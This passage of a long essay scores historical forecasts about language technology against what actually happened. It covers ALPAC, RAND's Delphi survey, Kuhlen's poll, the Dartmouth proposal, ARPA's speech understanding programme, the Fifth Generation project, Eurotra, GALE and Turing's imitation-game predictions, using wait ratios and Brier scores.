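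Its evidence on quality was less one-sided. In one study, people who read unedited machine translations of physics papers were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. That is a serious loss, but a physicist who would otherwise have waited months for a paper might well accept it.

François Kertesz, who helped run the technical information division at Oak Ridge, reported that 16 to 20 scientists there had regularly used unedited machine translations over the previous two years and were satisfied with them. The machine was no cheaper than a human translator, he said, but it was much faster. The committee's statement that there had been no useful machine translation of scientific text was therefore false when it was made, at least by the standard of what readers used.

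The committee had a higher standard, describing the goal as text "ultimately indistinguishable from text written by an American scientist". By that standard, the forecast was right if "immediate prospect" means ten years, because no machine could produce such text by 1976. The general public had to wait until at least 1997 even for rough translations. So the committee was right about time for every reader except the specialist, and probably right about cost for the US government in the 1960s.

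R. Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, responded to the report early in 1967 by predicting that "freely usable machine translation" would be available in four or five years, perhaps sooner. Specialists already had it, so he presumably meant translation that anyone could use. On that reading, his wait ratio is between 6 and 10, which is no better than Dostert's, although Macdonald had 13 more years of experience to draw on.

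Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, criticises the committee's methods. It considered only the US government's need for translation from Russian, and ignored businesses and countries where fewer people read English. It printed sentences from the 1954 demonstration beside output from 1964 and remarked that the older sentences were more readable, although the later systems were translating a real article on space biology. It also had 22 translators compare editing machine output with translating from scratch. Eight found editing harder, eight found it easier and six saw no difference, but the body of the report quoted at length a translator who had hated it. The committee's figure of $20 million for ten years of research included a good deal of money for computer equipment, and Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is more accurate. He still agrees that the committee was right to be sceptical about the quality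 of machine translation.

The report ended most American funding for about twenty years, which may have delayed progress a little and so helped the committee's forecast come true. But projects at Wayne State University and the University of Texas continued into the 1970s, researchers in other countries carried on, and none of them came close to the committee's standard. Generous funding after 1954 had not made Dostert's forecast come true either. It seems more likely that researchers lacked the computers, text and methods they needed, and that money alone would not have supplied all three by 1976.

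### The 1964 RAND survey

Two years before ALPAC reported, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US military, published a much more hopeful forecast, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964). The report described one of the first large Delphi surveys. Gordon and Helmer divided 82 respondents into six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Just over half worked or consulted for RAND. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke also took part.

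Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart. Respondents estimated the probability that each development would happen in different periods, and the organisers used these estimates to work out the year by which each person thought it had a 50% chance of happening. Between rounds, the organisers asked people with unusual opinions to give their reasons. An average of 14.5 people per panel answered each questionnaire, so the well-known total of 82 makes each forecast look better supported than it was.

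Three items concern language. The science panel considered "automated language translators". The automation panel considered a translator with correct grammar and a machine that could understand a standard IQ test and score above 150.

Gordon and Helmer plotted the translator forecasts as bars on two charts, ordered by median date. They also gave exact dates for some neighbouring items, which narrow the range for the translators. On the science panel's chart, translators come after new ultra-light materials, with a median of 1971, and before reliable weather forecasts, which had a median of 1975 when the panel agreed on them. A later chart of the survey's results shows a median of 1972 for translators, within that range. The translator with correct grammar comes between automatic tracking of all aircraft (1974) and the widespread use of computers for management decisions (1979).

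Across the survey, the middle half of the answers typically ran from about two-thirds to five-thirds of the median wait. For a median of 1972, this suggests that the middle half fell between roughly 1969 and 1977. The respondents also tended to reach 90% confidence after about 1.8 times the median wait, which would be 1978.

The panel's score depends on what it meant by a translator. Euratom had begun using a machine translator in 1963, before the survey was finished, so on the most lenient reading the panel predicted something that already existed. The panel probably meant a machine for general use, which the public got between 1997 and 2006. Those dates give the 1972 median a wait ratio of 4.1 to 5.3. The second item has a ratio of 3.5 to 5.4 if "correct grammar" means amateur level. If it means only that most sentences are grammatical, an earlier outcome date and a lower ratio are defensible.

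The IQ item is better defined because the organisers rewrote it twice. They first asked when computers would become "the most significant intelligence on earth", and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They replaced this with the IQ test, and the median answer was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. Finally, they explained that "comprehend" meant answering questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000. This definition judges understanding by performance, so Searle's attack on that view 16 years later does not affect the score.

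No outcome date used here matches an IQ test exactly, so the forecast is scored against the nearest one, 2024, when machines reached professional level on exam questions. This gives a ratio of 2.3 for the median and between 1.7 and 3.0 for the quartiles. The ratio is lower, and therefore better, than the one for translators only because the panel expected a longer wait for the IQ test. Its error in years was no smaller, since it was 34 years too early about the IQ test and 25 to 34 years too early about translators for the public.

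The narrowing of the answers is weak evidence of accuracy. Gordon and Helmer found that when they repeated a question, the gap between the quartiles typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original size. The upper quartile for the IQ test fell from "never" to 2000 as the wording changed, but 2000 was still much too early. The organisers also acknowledged that some respondents had answered questions they knew little about, and that some questions asked for a single date for something that was bound to happen gradually, such as translation.

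Bauman (2020) looks back at the survey for RAND in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* and lists automated translators among the predictions that came true, without checking the dates. By that test, a prediction of any invention counts as correct if the invention ever arrives, however late.

ALPAC and the science panel assessed machine translation within about two years of each other and disagreed. ALPAC was right about translation in general use. Its members had read the output of four systems and compared prices, while the science panel had to consider 49 possible breakthroughs, ranging from translators to communication with extraterrestrials.

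### Kuhlen's survey of 1982 and 1983

For *An International Delphi Poll on Future Trends in "Information Linguistics"*, Kuhlen sent questionnaires to 385 specialists in April 1982 and received 90 back. In the second round, in 1983, 56 people answered, 48 of whom had also answered the first. Two-thirds of the respondents had doctorates, and almost 60% had worked in the area for more than ten years.

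They rated 90 topics for importance, feasibility and date. For each topic they gave separate answers for research, meaning basic work mainly of theoretical interest, and for application, meaning working systems fit for routine tasks. The average dates include those for three topics close to abilities that people still argue about.

| Topic | Average date, research | Average date, application | Outcome date | Wait ratio, research | Wait ratio, application |
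|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic translation, useful to the public | 2000 | 2006 | 1997–2006 | 0.8–1.4 | 0.6–1.0 |
| The same, at amateur level | 2000 | 2006 | 2016–2018 | 1.9–2.1 | 1.4–1.5 |
| The same, at professional level | 2000 | 2006 | 2024–2025, disputed | 2.4–2.5 | 1.8 |
| Speech understanding, at the useful level | 2003 | 2006 | 2011 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Programming in natural language | 1998 | 2001 | 2021 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

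The outcome date for speech understanding is the year Apple put Siri on its phones. For programming, it is the year OpenAI introduced Codex, a system that turned English instructions into working programs. A stricter scorer could choose later dates for both.

These results are much better than RAND's. The date for translation in routine use, 2006, is the year Google launched its translation service. Kuhlen calculated this and the other averages from the experts' answers. Each expert ticked one of six boxes: already realised, 1984 give or take two years, 1989 give or take three, 1996 give or take ten, 2010 give or take ten, or "non-realistic".

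If five of every seven experts ticked 1996 and the other two ticked 2010, the average is 2000. If two ticked 1996 and five ticked 2010, it is 2006. The whole difference between research and application could therefore come from three experts in seven ticking the next box, 2010, instead of 1996.

The boxes also made it hard to be badly wrong. The 1996 box covers 1986 to 2006 and the 2010 box covers 2000 to 2020, so together they include every year in which translation reached the public or amateur level. Nobody could choose a date later than 2010, so no average could exceed it, and an expert who expected success in 2040 had to pick a date that seemed too early or tick "non-realistic". Experts who ticked "non-realistic" gave no year to average. The averages therefore describe only the experts who expected the event to happen, much as Mullins's average errors described only the events that had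 happened.

The feasibility ratings show how much doubt those averages leave out. On average, 70% of the experts rated a translation topic definitely or possibly feasible in research, but only 53% did so for application. Fully automatic translation was one of the two lowest-rated translation topics, so its figures were presumably lower. For speech topics, the averages were 64% and 46%, and speech understanding was also one of the two lowest-rated. Programming in natural language was one of the two software topics rated least feasible.

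The experts also became more doubtful between rounds. Their average rating for translation in application fell by almost ten percentage points, while their average date moved only from 1998 to 2000.

If we treat 53% as the group's probability that translation would reach routine use, its Brier score is 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. This calculation is rough, because the share of experts who call something possible is not the same as a probability, and Kuhlen's figure covers several topics. But it is a fairer measure than the match with 2006. The experts were almost evenly split on whether translation would work at all, and those who thought it would expected it in about the right decades.

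### Which method the experts expected

Dostert's team estimated that about 100 rules would be enough to handle 20,000 words. By 1964 the field had much more elaborate plans, but most researchers still preferred exact procedures to probabilistic methods and wanted to take exact procedures as far as they would go before trying anything else.

Weaver had been closer with his remark about codes. According to History of Information's *The Origin of Statistical Machine Translation*, people have since called his memorandum the origin of the statistical approach. This is a little generous, since he put more hope in the common structure of languages. Pierce was also right about the need for scale, although he wanted it to test grammars. In a statement printed with the ALPAC report, he warned that small experiments had "proved seriously deceptive" and that researchers would meet the real problems "only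 above a certain scale" of grammar, dictionary and text.

Kuhlen's list of topics is the best evidence of what specialists expected just before the methods changed. He based it on his own experience, advice from colleagues, and a trial with mostly German researchers. It includes parsing, the classification of verbs, common-sense knowledge, and frames and scripts, which are hand-built descriptions of typical situations. Its translation topics include better multilingual dictionaries, systems that work with a person, and systems for restricted kinds of text. Statistics appear in a few topics about indexing documents and organising technical vocabulary, but in none about translation.

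The dates suggest the same plan, with fully automatic translation growing out of the translation of restricted text. The experts expected translation of restricted text to reach routine use in 1992 and fully automatic translation to do so in 2006. Some may have privately expected a different route, but the questionnaire didn't include an option for the statistical methods that Google's translation service used when it opened in 2006.

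## Scoring the targets of government research programmes

A research agency has to decide what to pay for, so its plans usually name an ability, a budget and a deadline, whereas the experts in Kuhlen's survey only had to tick a date. Such a plan is a conditional forecast that a machine will have the ability by the deadline if the programme receives the budget.

A target may differ a lot from what anyone sincerely expects, partly because people who apply for money have reason to overpromise. Agencies also often fund several teams to pursue the same target, and only one has to reach it. If four teams each have an independent 30% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. A programme can therefore reach its target even if every team expected to fail.

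A forecast that depends on continued funding is void if a new government cuts the budget for reasons unrelated to the research. The scorer should then leave it out even if the machine is built, since counting only the successes would overstate the forecasters' accuracy. If the agency cuts the programme because it is going badly, the target should count as missed. If the agency changes the goal, the original target keeps its deadline, and the new one counts as a separate forecast from the day of the change. Otherwise a programme could avoid failure by lowering its goal until some machine met it.

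Each target needs two verdicts, one on whether a machine met the written conditions by the deadline and one on whether it could do the job the funder wanted it for. The second takes more judgement. The scorer should take the funder's purpose from the plan itself, because disappointed officials and proud researchers may each remember a purpose that suits them.

### The Dartmouth proposal

The earliest of these plans went to a private foundation, but the same rules apply. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) suggested that ten people spend two months of the next summer at Dartmouth College trying to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems and improve themselves. The proposers thought the group could make "a significant advance" in "one or more" of these.

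They suggested that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules. On this view, forming a generalisation means adding a new word and rules for the sentences that contain it. They acknowledged that nobody had stated the idea precisely or worked out any examples.

The proposers asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, the foundation gave $7,500. A strict scorer could call the forecast void because the project received little more than half the money requested and many participants stayed for only part of the summer.

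Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 1* (2013), judged the 1955 proposal very wrong because all the tasks proved much harder than the proposers had claimed. They still thought it had been reasonable at the time. The proposers had a record of solving hard problems with simple models, computers were already doing difficult mathematics, and nobody had a strong reason to think that parsing English would be much harder. A reader of their analysis compared the proposal to an engineering estimate, which people often adjust to fit the budget and deadline.

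Their verdict is fair as a judgment of the proposal's aims, but harsh given that the proposal promised only an advance on at least one problem. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought a program that proved theorems in logic, though they had done most of the work on it before they came. A lenient scorer could count it as an advance in problem solving, but there was no comparable advance in language.

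The proposal also claimed that the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs", not a lack of machine capacity. This claim has held up less well than the promise, because capacity was a very large obstacle, at least for language. The IBM 701, which one of the proposers had helped design, had 73,728 bits of memory, or about nine kilobytes. GPT-2, which is small by current standards, consists of 1.5 billion learned numbers.

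### Pierce's attack on speech recognition

By the late 1960s a few laboratories had computers that could recognise spoken words from a short list. In October 1969 John Pierce, who had chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation, published a letter in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* that questioned speech recognition research as a whole. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an online history, quotes him as comparing the field's appeal to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline". He thought most people in the field behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers".

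Pierce's forecast was that general-purpose speech recognition "seems far away", as quoted in slides from IEEE (2021), an engineers' association. He based it on how people listen. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, gives Pierce's example of a conversation on a noisy train, which a native speaker of English can follow and a fluent foreigner cannot. Both hear the same sounds, so the native speaker must be using knowledge of the language to guess much of what was said. Pierce concluded that a machine able to type whatever people said was "simply impossible" unless it had intelligence and knowledge of language comparable to a native speaker's.

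An unsigned, unfinished reply, dated the following month, survives among John McCarthy's files in SAILDART (1969), an archive of Stanford's AI laboratory. Its author agreed that typing out ordinary speech often requires understanding, but pointed out that nobody yet knew how much a machine could transcribe from sounds and grammar alone. Someone giving orders to a computer also has only a few sensible things to say at any moment, and a program can use that to guess what was said, much as a human listener uses the topic of a conversation. The goal seemed worthwhile because most people talk four to ten times as fast as they type.

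The reply also forecast that speech recognition programs might become economically useful for narrow jobs, such as controlling a shared computer, given computers ten times as fast and a few more years of work. At the time, programs could recognise 100 words in real time with 95% accuracy, which the author called "not good enough". The author accused Pierce of having already killed speech research at Bell Labs and of writing mainly for the people who funded it elsewhere. Furui confirms that the work at Bell Labs stopped. It resumed a few years later, when the Japanese telephone company NTT sent over a researcher named Itakura.

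Pierce named no date, but "far away" was right on any ordinary reading. Software for continuous dictation went on sale 28 years after his letter, and systems matched professional transcribers on recorded telephone conversations 47 or 48 years after it. The hedged forecast in the reply also did reasonably well, because in the 1970s a few firms bought machines that recognised a small set of words spoken separately, for jobs such as sorting parcels where workers had their hands full.

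Pierce was wrong about what a general transcriber would need. The systems of 2016 and 2017 did guess words from context, as he said a listener must, but they learned to do it from patterns in large collections of text. They could not have discussed what they transcribed. Bar-Hillel had made a similar mistake about translation.

### The speech understanding programme of 1971 to 1976

Pierce had complained that nobody could tell what the field was achieving. In 1971 ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, asked a study group under Newell whether a better system was feasible. ARPA's initial target was a machine that would understand 10,000 words over the telephone by 1973. In its report, quoted by KubeDojo, the group answered that three years was "not enough time". This sceptical forecast, made in a funding document, was correct. The group proposed easier conditions for 1976 and gave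 them "a moderate chance of success".

ARPA spent about $15 million on the programme over five years. Harpy, from Carnegie Mellon University, performed best of the four systems in the final comparison.

| Condition | Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Many, cooperative | Three men and two women |
| Setting | Quiet room, good microphone | Computer terminal room, microphone close to the mouth |
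| Adjustment to each speaker | Slight | 20 to 30 training sentences |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Permitted sentences | Highly artificial grammar, narrow task | Artificial grammar for finding documents |
| Semantic error | Below 10% | 5% |
| Computing per second of speech | About 300 million instructions | 28 million instructions |

A semantic error meant the system did the wrong thing, even if it had heard most of the words. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the machine produced the same database query as it would from a perfect transcript. In *Speech understanding systems* (1977), the programme's steering committee reported that Harpy recognised 91% of sentences correctly. Together with the 5% semantic error rate, this suggests that Harpy misheard something in about 4% of sentences but still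 produced the right query.

Harpy's test sample was large enough to be convincing. The system was wrong on about nine of 184 sentences, and if its true error rate had been 10%, the chance of so few errors would have been roughly 1%. Hearsay-II, built at the same university, had an error rate of 9% on its easier grammar, but it was tested on only 22 sentences and got two wrong. A third mistake would have put it above the 10% limit. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* gives Hearsay-II an error rate of 16% on about 100 sentences. The two other finalists had error rates of 56% and 76%.

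Reddy, who led the work at Carnegie Mellon, called the programme one of the few cases in AI of a five-year prediction that came true "on time and within budget". The prediction did come true if read literally, unless five speakers are too few to count as "many". If "moderate chance" meant 50%, the study group's Brier score is 0.25, and if it meant 70%, the score is 0.09.

#### What the grammar did

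Harpy's designers combined the permitted sentences and the pronunciations of every word into one network of 15,000 points. Every path through the network was a permitted sentence, so Harpy could not output any other kind. In a toy version, the sentences included "please help me" and "please show us everything". The program compared the incoming sounds with the network from left to right. At each step it kept the paths that matched nearly as well as the best one and dropped the others, so it usually had to check only about 3% of the network.

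The grammar made the task far easier by limiting which words could come next. In the official comparison, an average of 33 of the 1,011 words in the vocabulary were possible at any point. With 33 choices for each word, a seven-word sentence, the average length in the tests, has about 43 billion possibilities. Free choice among all 1,011 words would give about 25 billion times as many.

Erman and colleagues tested the effect by running Hearsay-II on 34 sentences with different vocabularies and grammars. Under the strictest grammar, raising the vocabulary from 250 to 1,011 words doubled the error rate from 5.9% to 11.8%. Loosening the grammar while keeping the vocabulary at 250 words raised the error rate to 20.6%. These are differences of only a few sentences, but they suggest that the artificial grammar helped more than the small vocabulary. The results also make the comparison between teams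 less fair than it looks, because the finalist with a 56% error rate had to choose among an average of 196 next words.

#### Whether ARPA got what it wanted

According to Daniel Crevier's history of AI, ARPA officials had hoped for a system that could take commands from a pilot, and felt cheated when they got one that required words in a particular order. This complaint is weak, because the 1971 conditions explicitly called for an artificial grammar. ARPA also had a new director, George Heilmeier, who was pressing for research with direct military uses, according to a May 1975 file in SAILDART (1975). He was already criticising the speech programme for having no link to projects that the armed services would take over. ARPA did not renew the programme, and did not return to language research until 1984.

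Harpy's speed and cost are a stronger reason to doubt that it met the intent. The study group's task had been to judge whether a system with "useful capabilities" was feasible. Harpy ran about 80 times slower than real time on Carnegie Mellon's computer, so it took about three and a half minutes to process an average sentence of 2.6 seconds. KubeDojo reports a processing cost of about five dollars per sentence, which hardly anyone would have paid to avoid typing seven words. Harpy met the speed condition only because the target assumed a much faster machine.

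Turn, who was close to the programme, made a separate forecast in *The Use of Speech for Man-Computer Communication* (1974), a RAND report for the agency. The report predicted that "in a few years" the research should make it technically and economically feasible to talk to computers. If a few years means three to five, the wait ratio is 3.2 to 5.3 for dictation with pauses, which reached the market in 1990, and 4.6 to 7.7 for continuous dictation. This sincere prediction about the programme's usefulness was badly wrong, even though the programme hit its target.

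### Japan's Fifth Generation and the American response

Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project in 1982. Muehlhauser quotes a textbook that calls it "a 10-year plan to build intelligent computers". The 1981 planning report called for a translation system with a 100,000-word vocabulary that would be 90% accurate and leave the other 10% to people. It also called for a machine that could take dictation with a vocabulary of at least 10,000 words.

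Ninety per cent accuracy in translation could mean several things. If a system gets each word right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, only about 12% of its 20-word sentences will be free of mistakes. If it gets 90% of sentences right, an editor has to correct only one in ten.

The scorer need not choose between these readings, because the project produced no such translator. The project spent more than 50 billion yen, about $400 million, and its central institute focused increasingly on parallel computers and logic programming. By 1992 it had machines that could perform over 100 million logical inferences per second, roughly the lower end of its hardware target. Under the rule for changed goals, the hardware target counts as met and the language targets count as missed. If amateur-level translation is close to what the planners wanted, the wait ratio is 3.4 to 3.6.

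The US Defense Department responded in 1983 with a plan called Strategic Computing, with projected spending of about $600 million in its first five years. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* gives the plan's speech targets as real-time understanding of 10,000 words in an office or 500 words in a noisy place. The planners chose these figures for particular uses, such as an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, so their intent is unusually clear.

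The programme helped to fund Sphinx, which Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1987. In *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon*, Reddy describes it as the first system to accurately recognise large-vocabulary continuous speech from any speaker. On a naval task with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, Sphinx got 94% of words right with a simple grammar that narrowed the next word to about 60 choices, and 71% without a grammar.

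By 1993, about when the plan's ten years ran out, American research systems could transcribe newspaper sentences read aloud, with a vocabulary of 20,000 words, but they still got more than one word in ten wrong. Systems that acted on speech worked with much smaller vocabularies, on subjects such as booking flights. The office target was therefore met for recognising words but not for understanding them, and no result from the programme clearly meets the target for noisy places. Dictation software could recognise words for ordinary office workers in 1997, which gives a wait ratio of 1.4. For understanding, the nearest date is 2011, when Siri appeared, which gives a ratio of 2.8.

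### Eurotra and GALE

In 1982 the European Community had seven official languages and needed translations between all of them. That November its governments approved Eurotra, a programme to create "a machine translation system of advanced design". They set aside 16 million ECU (the Community's unit of account) for five and a half years of work. The programme was to end with a working prototype for a limited subject and limited kinds of text.

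Eurotra's cost to the Community more than doubled, partly because Spain and Portugal joined and brought two more languages. Work continued into the early 1990s. Research groups across Europe wrote grammars and small dictionaries and built laboratory versions that could translate selected sentences. But nobody produced a prototype that translators could use, and the Commission's staff kept using Systran, an older American system the Commission had bought in 1976.

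A correspondent in *Letters to the Editor* (*Computational Linguistics*, 1990) wrote that Eurotra had by then run for about as long as American machine translation had before ALPAC, and that neither Eurotra nor the Japanese work could claim to have "finally made the case" for machine translation. Eurotra met neither the stated terms nor the intent of its plan. The Commission did not have machine translation for all its official languages until 2013, when it got a statistical system. That date gives a wait ratio of about 5.6.

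In 2005 ARPA, by then called DARPA, began Global Autonomous Language Exploitation (GALE), which cost tens of millions of dollars a year. DARPA wanted machines to turn Arabic and Chinese text and broadcasts into English that American officers could use without linguists. It set yearly accuracy thresholds instead of a single deadline, and a team that missed one could lose its funding. The thresholds began at 75% for text and 65% for speech, and rose to around 95% for text by the last year.

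To measure accuracy, an editor changed the machine's output as little as possible until it meant the same as a good human translation. Accuracy was then

1 − (number of edits / number of words).

This is a better test than comparing the output with a single human translation, because the machine isn't penalised for wording the sentence differently. But all edits count equally, so a translation that drops "not" from a 20-word sentence needs one edit and scores 95%, even though its meaning is reversed.

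The teams broadly reached the early thresholds, and the best systems came close to the later ones on Arabic news reports, which are formal and repetitive. They did much worse on Chinese, talk shows and web discussions. GALE therefore met some of its written targets but not their purpose, since the military still needed linguists when the programme ended. If amateur-level translation would have been enough, the wait ratio for a five-year programme is 2.2 to 2.6.

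### Meeting a target by narrowing the task

A team with a numerical target will look for the easiest version of the task that still counts. Harpy's builders relied on a grammar. GALE's best scores came from news reports rather than arguments on the web. Strategic Computing researchers reached the planned vocabulary for transcription, which is easier than understanding. The plans either allowed these choices or did not rule them out, so none of the teams cheated.

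Such results were also useful to later research. Harpy's way of dropping unpromising paths became standard in later speech recognition. Harpy's network came from an earlier Carnegie Mellon system called Dragon, in which James Baker had treated speech as a chain of probable steps. Baker later co-founded the dictation company Dragon Systems. The narrow task let researchers find out which methods worked, and one of those methods eventually worked on the broader task too.

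It is a mistake to treat the date of a narrow success as the date machines gained the general ability. Someone who heard in 1976 that a computer could understand 1,000 words of connected speech might reasonably have expected a usable product by 1980. To avoid this mistake, the scorer can list every limit in the target and check what happened when researchers relaxed one. Results available at the time already showed that Hearsay-II and Sphinx made many more errors with a looser grammar or none.

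Vague targets can't be gamed, but they have the worse problem of not showing when a programme is failing. Nobody could use Eurotra's target of an "advanced design" to tell after two years that the programme was in trouble, whereas GALE's yearly thresholds quickly showed which languages and kinds of text were lagging.

| Programme | Language target | Budget | Deadline | Result | Letter | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
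| Dartmouth, 1955 | Find how to make machines use language; a significant advance on at least one of four problems | $13,500 requested, $7,500 granted | Summer 1956 | A theorem-proving program, mostly written beforehand; no advance on language | Disputed overall; missed for language; arguably void | Missed |
| Speech understanding, 1971 | 1,000 words, artificial grammar, under 10% semantic error | About $15 million | 1976 | Harpy: 1,011 words, 5% error | Met | Missed: too slow and costly to use |
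| Fifth Generation, 1982 | Translation with 100,000 words at 90% accuracy; dictation with at least 10,000 words | Over 50 billion yen | 1992 | Parallel computers, but no such translator or dictation machine | Missed | Missed |
| Strategic Computing, 1983 | Real-time understanding of 10,000 words in an office, 500 in noise | About $600 million for the first five years, all subjects | About 1993 | 20,000 words transcribed with over 10% error; understanding only on narrow subjects | Partly met in an office; not shown in noise | Missed |
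| Eurotra, 1982 | Working prototype for all official languages, on a limited subject | 16 million ECU, later more than doubled | 1988, later extended | Laboratory versions with small dictionaries | Missed | Missed |
| GALE, 2005 | Arabic and Chinese into English, from 75% accuracy for text to about 95% | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Yearly, for about five years | Early thresholds broadly reached; later ones approached only on easy text | Partly met | Missed |

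## Scoring researchers, futurists and sceptics on machines that converse

### Turing's forecasts

Alan Turing's best-known forecast is easier to score than most government targets because it specifies a test (the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test), a time limit and a pass mark. Turing (1950) believed that "in about fifty years' time" computers could play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the person from the machine after five minutes. He assumed the computers would have about 10⁹ binary digits of storage.

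These figures belong only to the prediction, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out, though people often mistake them for the rules of the Turing test. The prediction is easier to fulfil than the test because it requires interrogators to be wrong only 30% of the time, not half.

| Evidence | How often interrogators were right about the machine | Difference from Turing's terms | Wait ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
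| Eugene Goostman, 2014 | 67% | Only 30 judges | 1.28 |
| Online game with 1.5 million players, 2023 | 60% | Two minutes; one partner at a time | 1.46 |
| GPT-4, 2024 | 46% | One partner at a time | 1.48 |
| GPT-4.5 with a persona, 2025 | 27% | Far more storage | 1.50 |

The earliest date depends on Goostman, the program that posed as a Ukrainian boy. Turing said on BBC radio in 1952 that the machine should be "permitted all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like", according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, so the pose is a weaker objection than the small number of judges. A program that people mistook for a human only 25% of the time would still convince ten or more of 30 judges about one time in five. The 2025 result is much firmer, since Jones and Bergen ran 254 games with that version of GPT-4.5.

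Turing expected a wait of about 50 years, and the actual wait was between 64 and 75. Mullins's rule allows an error of 30% of the forecast wait, so Turing was narrowly right only if Goostman counts.

The 70% figure also turned out to be undemanding. The 1966 program ELIZA won 20 of its 73 games against online participants in 2025, and two more wins would have taken it past Turing's threshold in that group. Those participants may have expected a machine to sound like ChatGPT and mistaken ELIZA's evasions for human rudeness. Still, a fairly modest program might have fulfilled the forecast well before 2014 if anyone had run enough games.

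The storage figure is the weakest part of the forecast. A capacity of 10⁹ binary digits is 125 megabytes, about as much working memory as a good home computer had in 2000. The Llama model that did well in 2025 has 405 billion learned numbers, which take up about 6,500 times as much space in the usual 16-bit format. If the storage figure is a condition of the forecast, the language models in the table don't meet it.

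Turing made two other forecasts that are quoted less often. One, in the 1950 paper, was that by the end of the century "one will be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". That has still not happened. Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) describes people who believe language models have passed the Turing test and show signs of thinking, others who believe they have passed without being intelligent, and others who deny they have passed. The wait ratio is therefore more than 1.5.

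In the 1952 broadcast, the mathematician Max Newman asked when a machine would stand any chance with "no questions barred", and Turing answered "at least 100 years". Jones and Bergen let participants ask anything, so on a literal reading machines refuted this forecast in 2025, and Turing's date was at least 27 years too late. If he meant a long interrogation by determined experts, the forecast is still open. But he said in the broadcast that the jury should not be expert about machines, which favours the literal reading. Turing therefore probably set this date too late, although he had set the date for a weaker standard too early.

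Alan Turing defended making such guesses in 1950. He wrote that conjectures suggest useful lines of research and do no harm as long as the author clearly distinguishes them from proved facts.

### Two lists from the 1960s

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke ended *Profiles of the Future* (1962) with a chart of inventions to come. A member of a pilots' forum, tinerj, copied out part of the chart, including translating machines by 1970, artificial intelligence by 2000 and machine intelligence that exceeds ours by 2080.

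Specialists had translating machines by 1963 or 1964, which gives a wait ratio of 0.1 to 0.3. For the public, the ratio is 4.4 to 5.5. Clarke's chart didn't define artificial intelligence, but if conversation on almost any subject is enough, the outcome date is 2022 and the ratio is 1.6. The forecast for 2080 isn't due yet. Tinerj concluded that most of the chart had come true, but the chart also put fusion power in 1990, and Tinerj's conclusion can't be used to judge the chart's dates because it ignores them.

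Clarke gave other dates elsewhere. In a Caltech magazine, he wrote of ultra-intelligent machines, "This will probably happen by the year 2001", shortly after writing that "nobody knows when". In a later timeline, in Flashbak's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicts The World In 2100*, AI reaches human level in 2020. His record should include all these dates, because choosing only one could make him look wise or foolish. In the introduction to *Profiles of the Future*, he defended himself by saying that he was trying to mark the limits of possible futures rather than describe the actual one. That defence is fair for most of the book, but less so for a chart with dates.

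Herman Kahn, co-founder of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations in *The Year 2000* (1967) that they thought very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Richard Albright checked them in 2002. Eight experts independently rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the writers had been thinking. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

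Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected 90–95% of the innovations to happen, which would make them hugely overconfident. Someone who gave every item a probability of 92.5% and saw 45 of 100 come true would have a Brier score of 0.47, almost twice as bad as always saying 50%.

Forecasts about language did better than the list as a whole. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were accurate. One item predicted widespread use of computers for intellectual help, including translation, teaching and medical diagnosis. The public got machine translation between 1997 and 2006, so the wait ratio for the translation part is 0.9 to 1.2. But the item combines several abilities, and few people in 2000 had a computer diagnose their illnesses.

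Kahn and Wiener put "true" artificial intelligence on a separate list of 25 less likely developments, which they called "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser takes this to mean a probability between 17% and 83%. Since true artificial intelligence didn't arrive by 2000, the forecast's Brier score is between 0.03 and 0.69, which could be excellent or terrible.

They also wrote that the book did not attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser thinks this disclaimer applies to the book's broad scenarios but not to its lists of inventions. That seems right, because sorting inventions by how likely they are is a form of prediction.

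### Kurzweil's dates for 2009 and 2019

Ray Kurzweil had built and sold reading machines and speech recognisers, so he knew more about language machines than the other futurists. He published forecasts with dates in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). The 1999 book describes life in 2009, 2019 and 2029 in enough detail for others to check.

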